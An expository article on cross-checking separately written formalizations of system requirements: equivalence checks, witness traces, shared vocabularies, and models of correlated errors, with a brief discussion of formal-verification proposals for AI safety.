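# Do separately written formalizations of one requirement share the same misunderstandings?

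## Formalizing the same requirement more than once

A requirement states in ordinary language what a system must do or must never do. Engineers who build chips, aircraft or medical devices often translate their requirements into a formal language, a logical notation in which every expression has one exact meaning. The translation is called a formalization, and the person, team or AI model that writes it is the formalizer. Formalizing a requirement lets a program check a design against it in every situation the design could encounter, while testers can only try the situations they think of.

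Ordinary sentences, however, usually have more than one exact meaning. An example is the pressure-vessel requirement "if the pressure stays above the limit for three seconds, the valve shall open". Most engineers would read it without trouble, but a formalizer has to answer three questions. Must the three seconds be unbroken, or may they add up, so that two seconds above the limit, a short dip and one more second would count? Must the valve open as soon as the time is up, or only eventually? Once open, must it stay open, or may it close again a moment later? Two answers to each question make eight readings, a reading being one exact meaning that the text can bear. The intent is what the author of the requirement meant. It may match one of the eight, though the author may well never have thought about the valve closing again.

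### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a system satisfies a formalization does not show that the formalization means what the prose requirement means. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, a protocol for checking designs and code that AI models write, calls the first property conformance and the second fidelity. Existing software can often decide conformance, but no procedure decides fidelity because, as Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, only the user knows which behaviours the user intends. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, likewise define "meaning the same" separately from any test a computer can run, and treat such tests as approximations.

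Suppose whoever wrote the valve requirement meant "at once", but the formalizer wrote "eventually", with no deadline. A controller that opens the valve an hour after the vessel has burst satisfies that formalization, and a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, will prove that it does. The proof is correct, but people who see the requirement marked as proved will probably stop worrying about the valve, and in that respect the proof is worse than none. A proved formalization that misstates the intent misleads people about every case, not only those a bad test would cover.

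Shashank had AI models formalize the requirements of four hardware designs, then checked correct and faulty versions of the designs against the results. He scored the results against a reference reading, the formalization that an experiment treats as the intent. A design violated a requirement in 244 cases, and a verification process that relied on the models' formalizations would have certified the requirement as satisfied in 56 of them, or 23%. One formalizer, working on a hardware queue, wrote the rule that the producer "shall not push while full" as an assumption about the queue's environment. The proofs then left out every case in which the producer pushes into a full queue, and two of the formalizer's properties became vacuous, true only because the situation they covered could no longer arise.

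Checks that take less work than a second formalization do not catch such errors reliably. *Sage* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into the proof language Lean, notes that a draft can drop a critical hypothesis or trivialize the claim and still pass the type checker. Looking for contradictions among the requirements may not help either. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports a test on 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine. The researchers rewrote each one by hand to contain a plausible safety defect, such as a changed threshold or a weakened trigger, and put it back among the other 63. All 64 altered sets remained free of contradiction. Every detection came from comparing the formalization of the altered requirement with that of the original. This is encouraging for comparison as a method, but the researchers had a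 correct version to compare against, which a project formalizing a requirement for the first time does not have.

### Proofs of safety for AI systems

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving an AI system a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme along these lines with £59 million, according to its funding call *Safeguarded AI* (2025).

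All such schemes depend heavily on the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as verification scales up "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it is difficult to write a specification without a substantial gap between what it states and what people intended.

The proposals come close to asking for specifications that people write separately. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it may be desirable to use several safety specifications, because a single adequate one is so hard to formulate, and they suggest that AI systems could generate examples of cases where two candidates differ. This is most of the method described below, but they don't require that the candidates come from writers who worked apart. If one person writes both specifications, comparing them will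 not reveal what that person got wrong in both. ARIA's programme relies on audit instead. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, wanted teams of humans to audit the mathematical models, and Ammann wants tools that help people do so by surfacing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A second formalization would help with such an audit, since it is a good source of edge cases where another competent writer understood the text differently.

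Formalizing a requirement more than once would not make a proof about an AI system complete. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes a ladder from properties through specification and implementation down to physical reality, with a substantial difficulty in each gap. Repeated formalization addresses only the top of the ladder, where someone turns what they want into a formula.

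### The procedure

In its simplest form the method has four steps.

1. Two or more formalizers receive the same text and work apart, without seeing each other's drafts.
2. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can hold together, tests whether the formalizations allow exactly the same behaviours. This is the equivalence check.
3. If they do, the project accepts the formalization.
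4. If they do not, the solver returns a witness, one concrete behaviour that one formalization allows and the other forbids, and the author of the requirement decides whether the system may behave that way.

The check has to compare the meanings of two formalizations because their wording is a poor guide to whether they agree. Mensfelt and colleagues note that formalizations of one sentence may differ in names, structure or level of abstraction, and two that look nothing alike can still allow the same behaviours.

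The witness lets the requirement's author settle a disagreement without reading any logic. For the valve, it might be a trace in which the pressure is above the limit for two seconds, dips below it for half a second, and is above it for two more seconds, and the valve never opens. A formalizer who wanted three unbroken seconds allows this, and one who adds up the seconds forbids it. Shashank's protocol presents every question about meaning to the author as a short signal trace, a conversation or a function call. His formalizers also do not see the design under test, which keeps them from writing down whatever the design happens to do and lets the comparison run before any design exists.

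Projects differ in how strict they are about accepting a formalization. Shashank keeps a requirement open if an earlier step flagged its wording as ambiguous, even when the formalizations agree. To avoid the need for human review, Dai and colleagues have one AI model formalize the task in two differently built languages and accept a specification only when a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

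The idea comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The finished programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. People compare formalizations earlier, before the system is in use, and resolve any disagreement before continuing, so a correct formalization is still considered when it is in the minority. Both methods are limited because separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson demonstrated this for programs in a 1980s experiment.

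Suppose whoever wrote the valve requirement meant three unbroken seconds and a valve that opens at once. Leaving aside whether the valve may close again, two formalizers can end up in any of four positions.

| Outcome | First formalization | Second formalization | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and right | unbroken, at once | unbroken, at once | The project accepts a correct formalization |
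| Agree and wrong | in total, at once | in total, at once | The project accepts a wrong formalization |
| Disagree, one right | unbroken, at once | unbroken, eventually | The author rejects a valve that opens an hour late, and the correct formalization remains |
| Disagree, none right | in total, at once | unbroken, eventually | The author rejects the late valve, and a wrong formalization remains |

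A machine can check whether two formalizations match each other, but not whether they match the intent. If both are wrong in the same way, the solver still reports that they are equivalent, and nothing in the procedure reveals this false agreement.

When the formalizers disagree and neither is right, the danger is smaller but remains. A witness shows that at least one formalization is wrong, but not that the other is right. In the table, the author's answer rules out "eventually" but not the other formalization, which still adds up the seconds. So the formalizers should revise using the answer and compare again. Here a second round would expose the remaining mistake, because the formalizer who wrote "eventually" had the three seconds right. Shashank's protocol allows for this by recording each answer as a decision that binds later readings.

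### Slips and misreadings

How often false agreement occurs depends on the kind of mistake formalizers make. A slip is an accidental error in writing down a requirement the formalizer understood correctly. For example, someone who knows that the valve must open after three seconds might type 20 readings instead of 30, when the sensor takes ten readings a second. Shashank tested his checks by planting faults of roughly this sort in formalizations: a missing condition, a reset signal with the wrong polarity, and a time limit one clock cycle off.

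A misreading occurs when a formalizer understands the text differently from how it was intended. One of Shashank's hardware designs was an arbiter, a circuit that selects which of several units may use a shared resource next. A sentence in its specification was meant to describe true round robin, with the units taking turns. Both formalizers, isolated from each other, made the same mistake of reading it literally as an instruction to "shift the priority by one position".

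Separate work protects well against slips, because a formula can be mistyped in many ways and two formalizers falsely agree only if their errors have exactly the same effect. If one formalization has a mistaken 20 and the other lacks a condition, the solver can easily find a case where they differ. Misreadings are more likely to coincide. The valve sentence has only eight readings, and whatever makes one of them tempting, such as a familiar phrase, a missing word or a convention of the trade, can affect every formalizer. Working separately stops formalizers from copying one another but doesn't remove the influence of the sentence they all read.

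The distinction is less clear with AI models. Dai and colleagues give the example of a small programming task, which is to return the largest position at which a number in a list is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The wording is hardly ambiguous. Yet when they drew thirty formalizations from one model, eight allowed the answer −1 for any list and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong formula. That error is hard to call a misreading, but it was plainly not a random slip either. Runs of one model can evidently share errors in how they write a formula as well as in how they read the requirement.

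Wording alone can also cause an error. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a system that uses small language models to translate requirements into temporal logic. In one test, the sentence "requests are not granted", combined with two other requirements, produced the correct formula. When the researchers replaced it with "no request shall be granted", which seems to mean the same, they got a different formula. Formalizers who work separately on one requirement all receive the same wording, so if that wording causes one copy of a model to make an error, it may cause every copy to make one.

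## Checking whether two formalizations mean the same

Two formulas mean the same if each implies the other, so that every behaviour that satisfies one also satisfies the other. To test this, a solver searches for a behaviour that satisfies formula A and violates formula B, then for one that satisfies B and violates A. Any behaviour it finds is a witness that the formulas differ. If it proves that neither kind of behaviour exists, the formulas are equivalent.

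Sometimes the witness is a single number. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* gives the example of a permitted temperature range for dialysate, the fluid that cleans a patient's blood during dialysis. One formalization left out both endpoints, 33°C and 40°C, one included both, and one included 40°C but not 33°C. Those two temperatures are enough to tell all the formalizations apart. When a requirement is about time, the witness has to be a sequence of events.

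### A witness for the valve

Take the valve requirement again: "if the pressure stays above the limit for three seconds, the valve shall open". Suppose a sensor records the system once a second, and each sample stands for one full second. Let p mean that the pressure is above the limit and v that the valve is open. Temporal logic adds the operators X, "at the next sample", and F, "now or at some later sample". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", a formalizer who wants three unbroken seconds and one who adds the seconds up could write:

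- Unbroken: ¬F(p ∧ X(p ∧ X(p ∧ ¬v)))
- In total: ¬F(p ∧ XF(p ∧ XF(p ∧ ¬v)))

The unbroken formula rules out three consecutive samples above the limit with the valve closed at the last one. The total formula, whose text differs by two letters, rules this out for any three samples above the limit, however far apart they are.

One direction of the check is easy. Three successive samples are a special case of three samples, so the total formula forbids everything that the unbroken formula forbids. Any witness must therefore be a behaviour that the unbroken formula allows and the total formula forbids. It needs three samples above the limit that do not come in a row, so there must be at least one sample below the limit in between. That makes four samples, and four are enough:

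| Sample | Pressure | Successive samples above the limit | Total samples above the limit | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above | 1 | 1 | closed |
| 2 | above | 2 | 2 | closed |
| 3 | below | 0 | 2 | closed |
| 4 | above | 1 | 3 | closed |

At sample 4 the total formula requires an open valve and the unbroken formula does not.

A program can find this trace by turning each formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a trace one sample at a time. The automaton for the unbroken formula tracks whether the current run above the limit is zero, one, or at least two samples long, and whether a violation has already occurred. The automaton for the total formula tracks the total in the same way. Each has four states, so there are sixteen pairs of states. The program feeds both automata the same samples and searches the pairs they can reach for one in which only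 one automaton has recorded a violation. For the trace in the table, the pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), and (0, 2), and the fourth sample then violates only the total formula. The search always ends because the number of pairs is finite. If it ends without finding such a pair, the formulas are equivalent.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use traces of this kind to work out which formula a user has in mind. In their example of a delivery robot, one candidate formula required only that a delivery follow every pickup, while the other also ruled out a second pickup before the delivery. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the first formula but violates the second. When no trace distinguishes two candidates, the program discards one without asking the user. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, compute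 automata that describe all the traces that satisfy one candidate formula but violate another.

### What the formalizers have to share

An equivalence check works only if both formulas use p and v for the same things. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) therefore defines the check for two formulas over the same signature, meaning the same set of symbols. If one formalizer writes "p" and the other "overpressure", the solver treats them as unrelated. It can then return a witness in which one is true and the other false, which is no evidence that the formalizations differ in meaning.

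One option is to match the variable names afterwards. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, had GPT-4 formalize the statement that 0.666… times 6 is 4. Two correct outputs used different variable names, and a prover could not show them equivalent until the variables were matched. With n variables on each side, there are n! ways to pair them, or more than three million for ten variables, so Li and colleagues use shortcuts such as pairing names with similar spellings.

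Gupte and Ramesh (2025), in *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-generated Outputs for Requirement Verification*, matched variables by hand for seat-belt requirements at General Motors and found it the most time-consuming step. Sometimes it was impossible, as when one formalization treated "vehicle in motion" as a yes-or-no variable and another as an integer, leaving no direct match between them. Matching may also hide a real difference. One of their requirements applied when the average speed was at or above a threshold, and another only when it was above the threshold. Only the first applies at exactly the threshold speed, yet Gupte and Ramesh report a proof that the two are equivalent. This could have happened if they treated each comparison as a single variable and declared the two variables the same.

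Most projects avoid the problem by fixing the vocabulary before anyone formalizes. The dialysis researchers put the same 85 typed variables into every prompt. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) translated Texas statutes into logic using a shared vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates. In Shashank's protocol, the formalizers may refer only to a design's declared inputs and outputs, plus their own bookkeeping variables, such as a counter.

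The formalizers also need a common model of time. Saha and colleagues give a formula stating that some condition q holds now and that, whenever q holds, it fails at the next step and holds again at the step after that. On endless traces this means that q holds at every other step, but no finite trace satisfies it, because the last q has no step two places later. The same issue arises if a formalizer lets the valve open "eventually". If traces are endless, no finite recording can violate that reading, since the valve might still open, whereas if traces are finite, a recording that ends with the valve closed after three seconds of high pressure violates it.

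Each of these preparations settles part of what the formalizers were supposed to decide separately. The definition of p determines whether a pressure exactly at the limit counts as above it, and the definition of v determines whether a half-open valve counts as open. At one sample a second, a dip that begins and ends between two samples is not recorded, so everyone's formula treats the pressure as if it had never dipped.

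The vocabulary can even settle the main question. Suppose it had included a variable called "seconds above limit", a timer that resets to zero at every dip. Both formalizers would probably have written "if seconds above limit is at least 3, the valve is open", and the check would have passed, because whoever defined the timer had already decided how to treat dips. Amrollahi and colleagues make a choice of this kind when they replace a long list of protected species with a single predicate. This is sensible because it keeps formulas short, but comparing formalizations can then never reveal that a species is missing from the list.

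Software sometimes makes these choices. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services product that turns company policies into logic and checks chatbot answers against them. It builds its vocabulary from the policy document and merges variables whose descriptions are similar. If it merges two that should be separate, every later translation contains the mistake, however many models do the translating. Formalizers can also share the same division of the text. Shashank's hardware formalizers all worked from one prepared list of requirements, so they could not disagree about where one requirement ended and the next began.

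A finer vocabulary leaves more decisions to the formalizers. If it supplies the pressure and the limit as numbers, each formalizer has to choose between "greater than" and "at least", and the check can reveal a disagreement. But no vocabulary is complete, and gaps cause false alarms. Amrollahi and colleagues found that when a needed predicate was missing, two formalizations of a rule used different approximations of it and failed the check. Formalizers who never communicate still share the vocabulary and the text, so adding more formalizers won't expose an error in either.

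Two formalizers with identical vocabularies can still interpret a requirement differently. Saha and colleagues discuss the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 stand for two places. One formalizer may take "first" to forbid passing through AP2 on the way to AP1, while the other may not. The trace AP2, AP1, AP2 exposes this difference because it satisfies only the formalization that allows the earlier visit to AP2.

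### Strict, contextual and contract comparison

The check so far tests for strict equivalence, which means that the formulas agree on every behaviour the vocabulary can express. This is often too demanding, because two formalizations may differ only on behaviours that another requirement already forbids.

Suppose a second requirement for the valve controller is that the high-pressure signal, once on, shall stay on until the controller restarts. If every trace begins at a restart, the signal cannot go on, off and on again, so the four-sample witness breaks this requirement. In every trace that meets it, the number of successive samples above the limit always equals the total number above the limit. The unbroken and total formulas are then equivalent in context, meaning that they agree on all behaviours that satisfy the other requirements. In Shashank's definition, a behaviour belongs to the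 context only if it meets every other requirement under both formalizers' readings.

Comparing formalizations in the context of the other requirements can remove many pointless disagreements. Shashank tried this on the instructions for a product-launch email. Formalizers disagreed about four instructions, but two of those disagreements arose only for emails that broke other instructions. Another task was a function that computes the price of an online order. Three readings of it differed under strict comparison because two of them stated the price rules only for calls that return a result, but in context all three were equivalent on every requirement.

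Relying on context is safe only if the system stays within it. If the high-pressure signal can drop out, the four-sample trace is possible again, and the two readings can again disagree about the valve. Shashank therefore accepts agreement in context only when a proof shows that the design meets every other requirement under both readings. This rule accepted over four times as many readings as strict equivalence did.

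Using other requirements as context also works poorly for requirements about what happens when something else goes wrong. The dialysis specification has one requirement for venous pressure falling below its lower limit and another that keeps venous pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the second is used as context, pressure never falls below the limit. Two formalizations that required opposite responses to low pressure would then count as equivalent, even though low pressure is exactly when the response matters. Strict comparison seems better for such a requirement.

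Formalizations often contain assumptions about the environment as well as guarantees that the system must meet. A contract combines an assumption with a guarantee. The guarantee must hold at each moment if the assumption has held up to then, and the system has no further obligations once the environment breaks the assumption. Comparing two contracts means comparing all the behaviours that each contract allows as a whole, with each guarantee applied under its own formalizer's assumption.

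Comparing the guarantees only where both formalizers' assumptions hold is unsound, because one formalizer's assumption can exclude the cases in which the guarantees differ. In the extreme case, an assumption that no behaviour satisfies makes any two guarantees agree.

Shashank made this mistake in an earlier version of the protocol, which pooled the formalizers' assumptions. One formalizer had assumed that the producer never pushes into a full queue. A separate check on whether assumptions were legitimate accepted this one, since a producer can always refrain from pushing. But pooling applied the assumption to the other formalizer's work too, so the comparison skipped every push into a full queue. In four cases, the protocol then certified requirements that the designs violated. These were the only such errors that version made.

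Comparing contracts prevents this. Suppose the queue must never overwrite a stored item. The formalizer with the extra assumption allows a trace in which the producer pushes into a full queue and an item is lost, because the assumption has already failed. The other formalizer forbids that trace. Pooling the assumptions excludes the trace from the comparison, whereas comparing contracts keeps it as a witness that the two formalizations differ. When Shashank switched to comparing contracts, every contract from the first formalizer was weaker than its counterpart, and the four errors disappeared.

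### Timeouts, bounds and empty formulas

A solver doesn't always reach an answer. For some kinds of formula no procedure can settle every case, and for others the search can take too long, even when the arithmetic is simple. Two of Shashank's readings multiplied the same two quantities in opposite orders, and solvers that represent numbers as individual bits ran out of time trying to prove the products equal. A solver that worked with integers identified them as the same polynomial.

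A project has to decide how to count unfinished checks. Shashank never counts one as agreement, and Amrollahi and colleagues counted the seven cases in which their solver returned "unknown" or an error as unverified. This leads to some unnecessary review, but counting them as agreement could let a wrong formalization through. Treating an unfinished proof as evidence of a difference would also be a mistake. Gupte and Ramesh call a language model's failure to complete a proof "a key indicator of a discrepancy", but the model may have missed a proof that exists.

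Many tools make the problem easier by checking only traces up to a certain length, but they can then miss differences that appear only in longer traces. In the valve example, the unbroken and total formulas agree on every trace of three samples or fewer, so a check limited to three samples would report no difference. At ten samples a second, the shortest trace on which they differ has 31 samples, so a check that covered exactly three seconds would miss it by one sample.

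A bound is safe if any disagreement provably shows up within it. For the two valve automata, fifteen samples suffice, because a shortest path to a disagreement never visits any of the sixteen pairs twice. Shashank proves a similar result for functions that keep no memory between calls. If two readings have no assumptions and each rule looks back at most d calls, any disagreement between them shows up on some sequence of at most d + 1 calls. Checking pairs of calls was therefore enough for the online-order function, whose rules looked back one call.

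Two formulas can also be equivalent because no trace can violate either one. *FVEval*, a benchmark for hardware assertions by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), contains a plausible example. The task was to state that when data enters a queue, the queue eventually releases it. GPT-4o wrote this with a weak form of "eventually", which no trace can violate because the release may always come later. The benchmark gave the assertion partial credit because the correct one implies it, but every formula implies an assertion that cannot be violated. If two formalizers had both used the weak form, a solver would have reported full equivalence.

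Extra queries can catch this. The dialysis researchers ask whether a requirement's trigger can ever occur and whether any behaviour could violate the requirement. Shashank tests each property against a model that permits every behaviour, since a property that holds there constrains nothing. A related problem arises when a translation contradicts a claim's premises, because the two together logically imply any conclusion. An and colleagues' service does not count such a translation as support.

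The problem is harder in mathematics, because all theorems are logically equivalent to one another. Li and colleagues point out that a correct formalization of their multiplication statement counts as equivalent to "4 = 4". Requirements don't have this problem as long as some behaviour could violate them, which is another reason to check for such a behaviour before comparing formalizations.

### Where the original sentence comes in

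The solver receives the two formulas, perhaps with background constraints and the other requirements, but not the sentence that the formalizers read. If someone replaced the valve requirement with its opposite after the formalizers had finished, the result would not change. Even a completed check therefore shows only how the two formulas relate, and only for behaviours that the vocabulary can express.

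Amrollahi and colleagues run into this in their method, which translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and formalizes that English again. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formalization will probably also leave it out, so the two formalizations will agree even though both are wrong.

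## How much agreement is worth: the probability of a shared error

Agreement between two formalizations is good evidence that they are correct only if two wrong ones would probably have differed, so its strength depends on how often formalizers make the same mistake. Engineers worked out most of the relevant mathematics in the 1980s for N-version programs, but it needs one addition before it applies to formalizations.

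### Two error rates and a correlation

Suppose two formalizers work through the same long list of requirements. The first gets a share p₁ of them wrong (the formalization differs from the intent), and the second a share p₂. If their errors were statistically independent, both would be wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the list. With error rates of 10% and 5%, that is 0.5%, or one requirement in 200.

To allow for dependence, let E₁ be 1 for each requirement the first formalizer gets wrong and 0 for the rest, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only where both are wrong, so its average is the chance of a double error. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is P(both wrong) − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation r. Since a quantity that is 1 with probability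 p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), it follows that

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of AI models that judge whether claims are true. In one comparison, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.25. At that correlation, the formalizers with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 2.1% of requirements, about four times the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent.

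The two formalizers cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so P(both wrong) is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Here that limit is 5%, ten times the figure for independence. The formula reaches 5% when r is about 0.69, so the weaker formalizer can repeat every error the stronger one makes even when the correlation is well below 1. If the two error rates add up to more than 100%, some of the errors must overlap, and P(both wrong) is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

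When choosing a second formalizer, error rates matter as well as correlation, as Gorbett and colleagues stress. If two formalizers are each wrong on 5% of requirements and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 1.7% of requirements. Replacing one of them with someone who is wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other's, raises that figure slightly, to 1.9%.

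A project cannot work out r from its own formalizations, because it would need to know which ones are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. Suppose two models both accept the first claim and reject the second. They are both right if the first claim is true and share an error if it is false, but their answers are the same either way. Similarly, if two formalizers agree on 90 requirements out of 100, the project cannot tell from their agreement how many of those 90 they both got wrong.

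### Why people who work apart err on the same requirements

The formula describes dependence but not its cause. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that dependence can arise without copying or communication, simply because some tasks are harder than others.

Two similar coins illustrate the idea. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26. It is higher because both coins are tossed under the same condition. Although neither coin influences the other, a tail on one makes it slightly more likely that the condition is the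 one that favours tails.

In their model of software, the condition is an input to a program. For formalizations it is natural to use a requirement instead. Let θ be the difficulty of a requirement, meaning the share of all the formalizers a project might have hired who would get it wrong. If the project draws two of them at random and they work apart, both get that requirement wrong with probability θ². Across the whole list, the chance of a double error is the average of θ². By the definition of variance,

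average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right would be the probability of a shared error if errors were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every requirement is equally difficult.

Suppose a project has 95 easy requirements with θ = 0.02 and 5 hard ones with θ = 0.8.

| | 95 easy requirements | 5 hard requirements | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
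| Difficulty θ | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.059 on average |
| Expected errors by one formalizer | 1.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Expected double errors | 0.04 | 3.2 | 3.24 |

Both formalizers are wrong with probability 0.0324. If their errors were independent, the probability would be 0.059², or about 0.0035. The true probability is more than nine times that, and almost all of it comes from the five hard requirements. An error by the first formalizer is probably on a hard requirement, since 4 of the expected 5.9 errors fall there. When the first formalizer gets a requirement wrong, the second has a 55% chance of getting it wrong too, compared with 5.9% for a requirement picked at random.

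The gap can be much wider when errors are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every version of a program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly. On the remaining inputs, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails varies from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two versions fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate that independence predicts.

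More careful work does not necessarily help much. If the formalizers in the table halved their error rate on the easy requirements, the chance of a double error would fall only from 3.24% to 3.21%. Rewriting one hard requirement to make it easy would reduce that chance to 2.6%. The extra care would also raise the correlation between the formalizers' errors from 0.52 to 0.63, because most of the errors it removes are ones they did not share. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the problem, and one reason to agree with them is that the correlation can rise when the work improves.

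A third formalizer removes only about a fifth of the double errors here. The probability that all three are wrong is the average of θ³, which is 2.6%. If the errors were independent, the third formalizer would remove 94% of the double errors.

Voting makes errors even more likely on the hard requirements. When θ = 0.8, a majority of three formalizers has a 90% chance of being wrong, and a majority of five has a 94% chance. Eckhardt and Lee show that voting increases the chance of error wherever θ exceeds one half, and that a large enough panel can therefore do worse on average than a single version if such inputs are common enough.

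The model's two main assumptions are that the formalizers are a random sample from some population and that they err independently on any given requirement. The value of θ depends on the population, since a requirement about venous pressure may be hard for programmers and easy for dialysis nurses. Copying breaks the independence assumption, and ordinary management can too. Littlewood and colleagues mention that when one team finds a fault in a specification, the project's managers may send a correction to every team. This makes the requirement easier for everyone if the correction is right, but can give everyone the same error if it is wrong.

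Even where the assumptions hold, the results are averages over all the pairs of formalizers a project might have drawn, and a particular pair may do better. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs can fail on entirely separate inputs even if the programs come from a population for which every input is equally difficult. Such a pair does not contradict the average result. The model also does not assume that errors on different requirements are unrelated. If ten requirements use the same misunderstood term, the expected number of double errors stays the same, but they come in clusters, so one project may have none and the next may have ten.

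A more serious limitation is that nobody knows θ for a new requirement. Estimating it would take many separate formalizations of the same sentence and a known correct answer. So the model gives a reason to distrust calculations that assume independence, but it doesn't provide a number to replace them. Littlewood and colleagues draw the same conclusion for software. Two versions that each fail once in a thousand times do not make a system that fails once in a million, so engineers have to measure how often the pair fails.

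### Formalizers with different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws everyone from one population, so whatever is hard for one formalizer tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this restriction. In their model the two versions come from different methods, A and B, which might mean different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B. For a given requirement, both formalizers are wrong with probability θ_Aθ_B, and over the whole list

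P(both wrong) = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If each requirement is equally hard under both methods, this reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's result. But a covariance can be zero or negative, whereas a variance is never negative. The covariance is negative when requirements that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two formalizers are then wrong together less often than if their errors were independent.

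If methods A and B each have five hard requirements on the earlier list, with none in common, then ten requirements have a double-error probability of 0.8 × 0.02 and the other ninety have 0.02². The average is 0.2%, compared with 0.35% for independence and 3.24% for two formalizers who use the same method. But if just one requirement is hard under both methods, the average rises to 0.8%, more than twice the independent rate.

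*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes how negative dependence can arise in practice. Two programs each had a faulty function that returned 0 or 1. When one function failed, it always returned 1, and when the other failed, it always returned 0. Only one of those values could be wrong for a given input, so the functions never failed together.

A partner who finds different requirements hard can be much less accurate and still reduce shared errors. Suppose a formalizer who uses method A needs a partner. A second user of A is wrong on only 5.9% of requirements, but the two are wrong together on 3.24%. A partner whose errors are unrelated to which requirements are hard for A would produce fewer double errors as long as that partner was wrong less than 55% of the time. With an error rate near that limit, the partner would cause disagreements on about half the list, and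 the author would have to settle them all. Above 55%, a second user of A is the better partner. Littlewood and colleagues make the general point that a very different but much less reliable method can be a worse choice than a second version made with the better method.

These results suit a project that accepts a formalization only when everyone agrees, because an error can then get through only if everyone makes one. Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, a system that fails only if every version fails does best when its versions are spread as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five versions and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no equally simple rule for systems in which two versions out of three can outvote the third. Mixing methods can make such a system worse, so a project that votes on its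 formalizations cannot assume that mixing will help.

Littlewood and Miller still assume that errors are independent once the requirement and the methods are fixed. Their model also doesn't establish whether the difficulties of real methods differ enough, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. There is reason to doubt that assumption for formalizations, because even formalizers with different notations and training work from the same sentence, which may leave out a condition. Experiments are needed to show whether deliberate differences help in practice.

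### The same wrong meaning

Both models count double errors, whether or not the errors are alike. Eckhardt and Lee say that their "coincident errors" include different wrong outputs as well as identical ones. This makes sense for a flight controller, which can fail either way if most of its programs are wrong. But when people compare formalizations before building anything, two wrong ones produce a false agreement only if they have the same meaning. If they differ, the difference leads to a question for the requirement's author. The rate of false agreement could therefore be anywhere from zero to the 3.24% calculated above.

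Comparing formalizations also avoids one kind of dependence found in running programs. Bishop explains that if a program combines many conditions with "or", an error in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. Two versions with unrelated errors can then fail together, because the same inputs reveal both errors. An equivalence check does not depend on which inputs occur.

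What matters, then, is how formalizers spread over the possible meanings of one requirement. Let q₀ be the probability that a formalizer produces the correct meaning, and q₁, q₂ and so on the probabilities of the various wrong ones. Formulas that a solver proves equivalent count as one meaning. Two formalizers who work apart both produce meaning i with probability qᵢ², so

P(agree) = q₀² + q₁² + q₂² + …

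and the chance that an agreement is right is q₀² divided by this sum. With n formalizers, n replaces the exponent 2.

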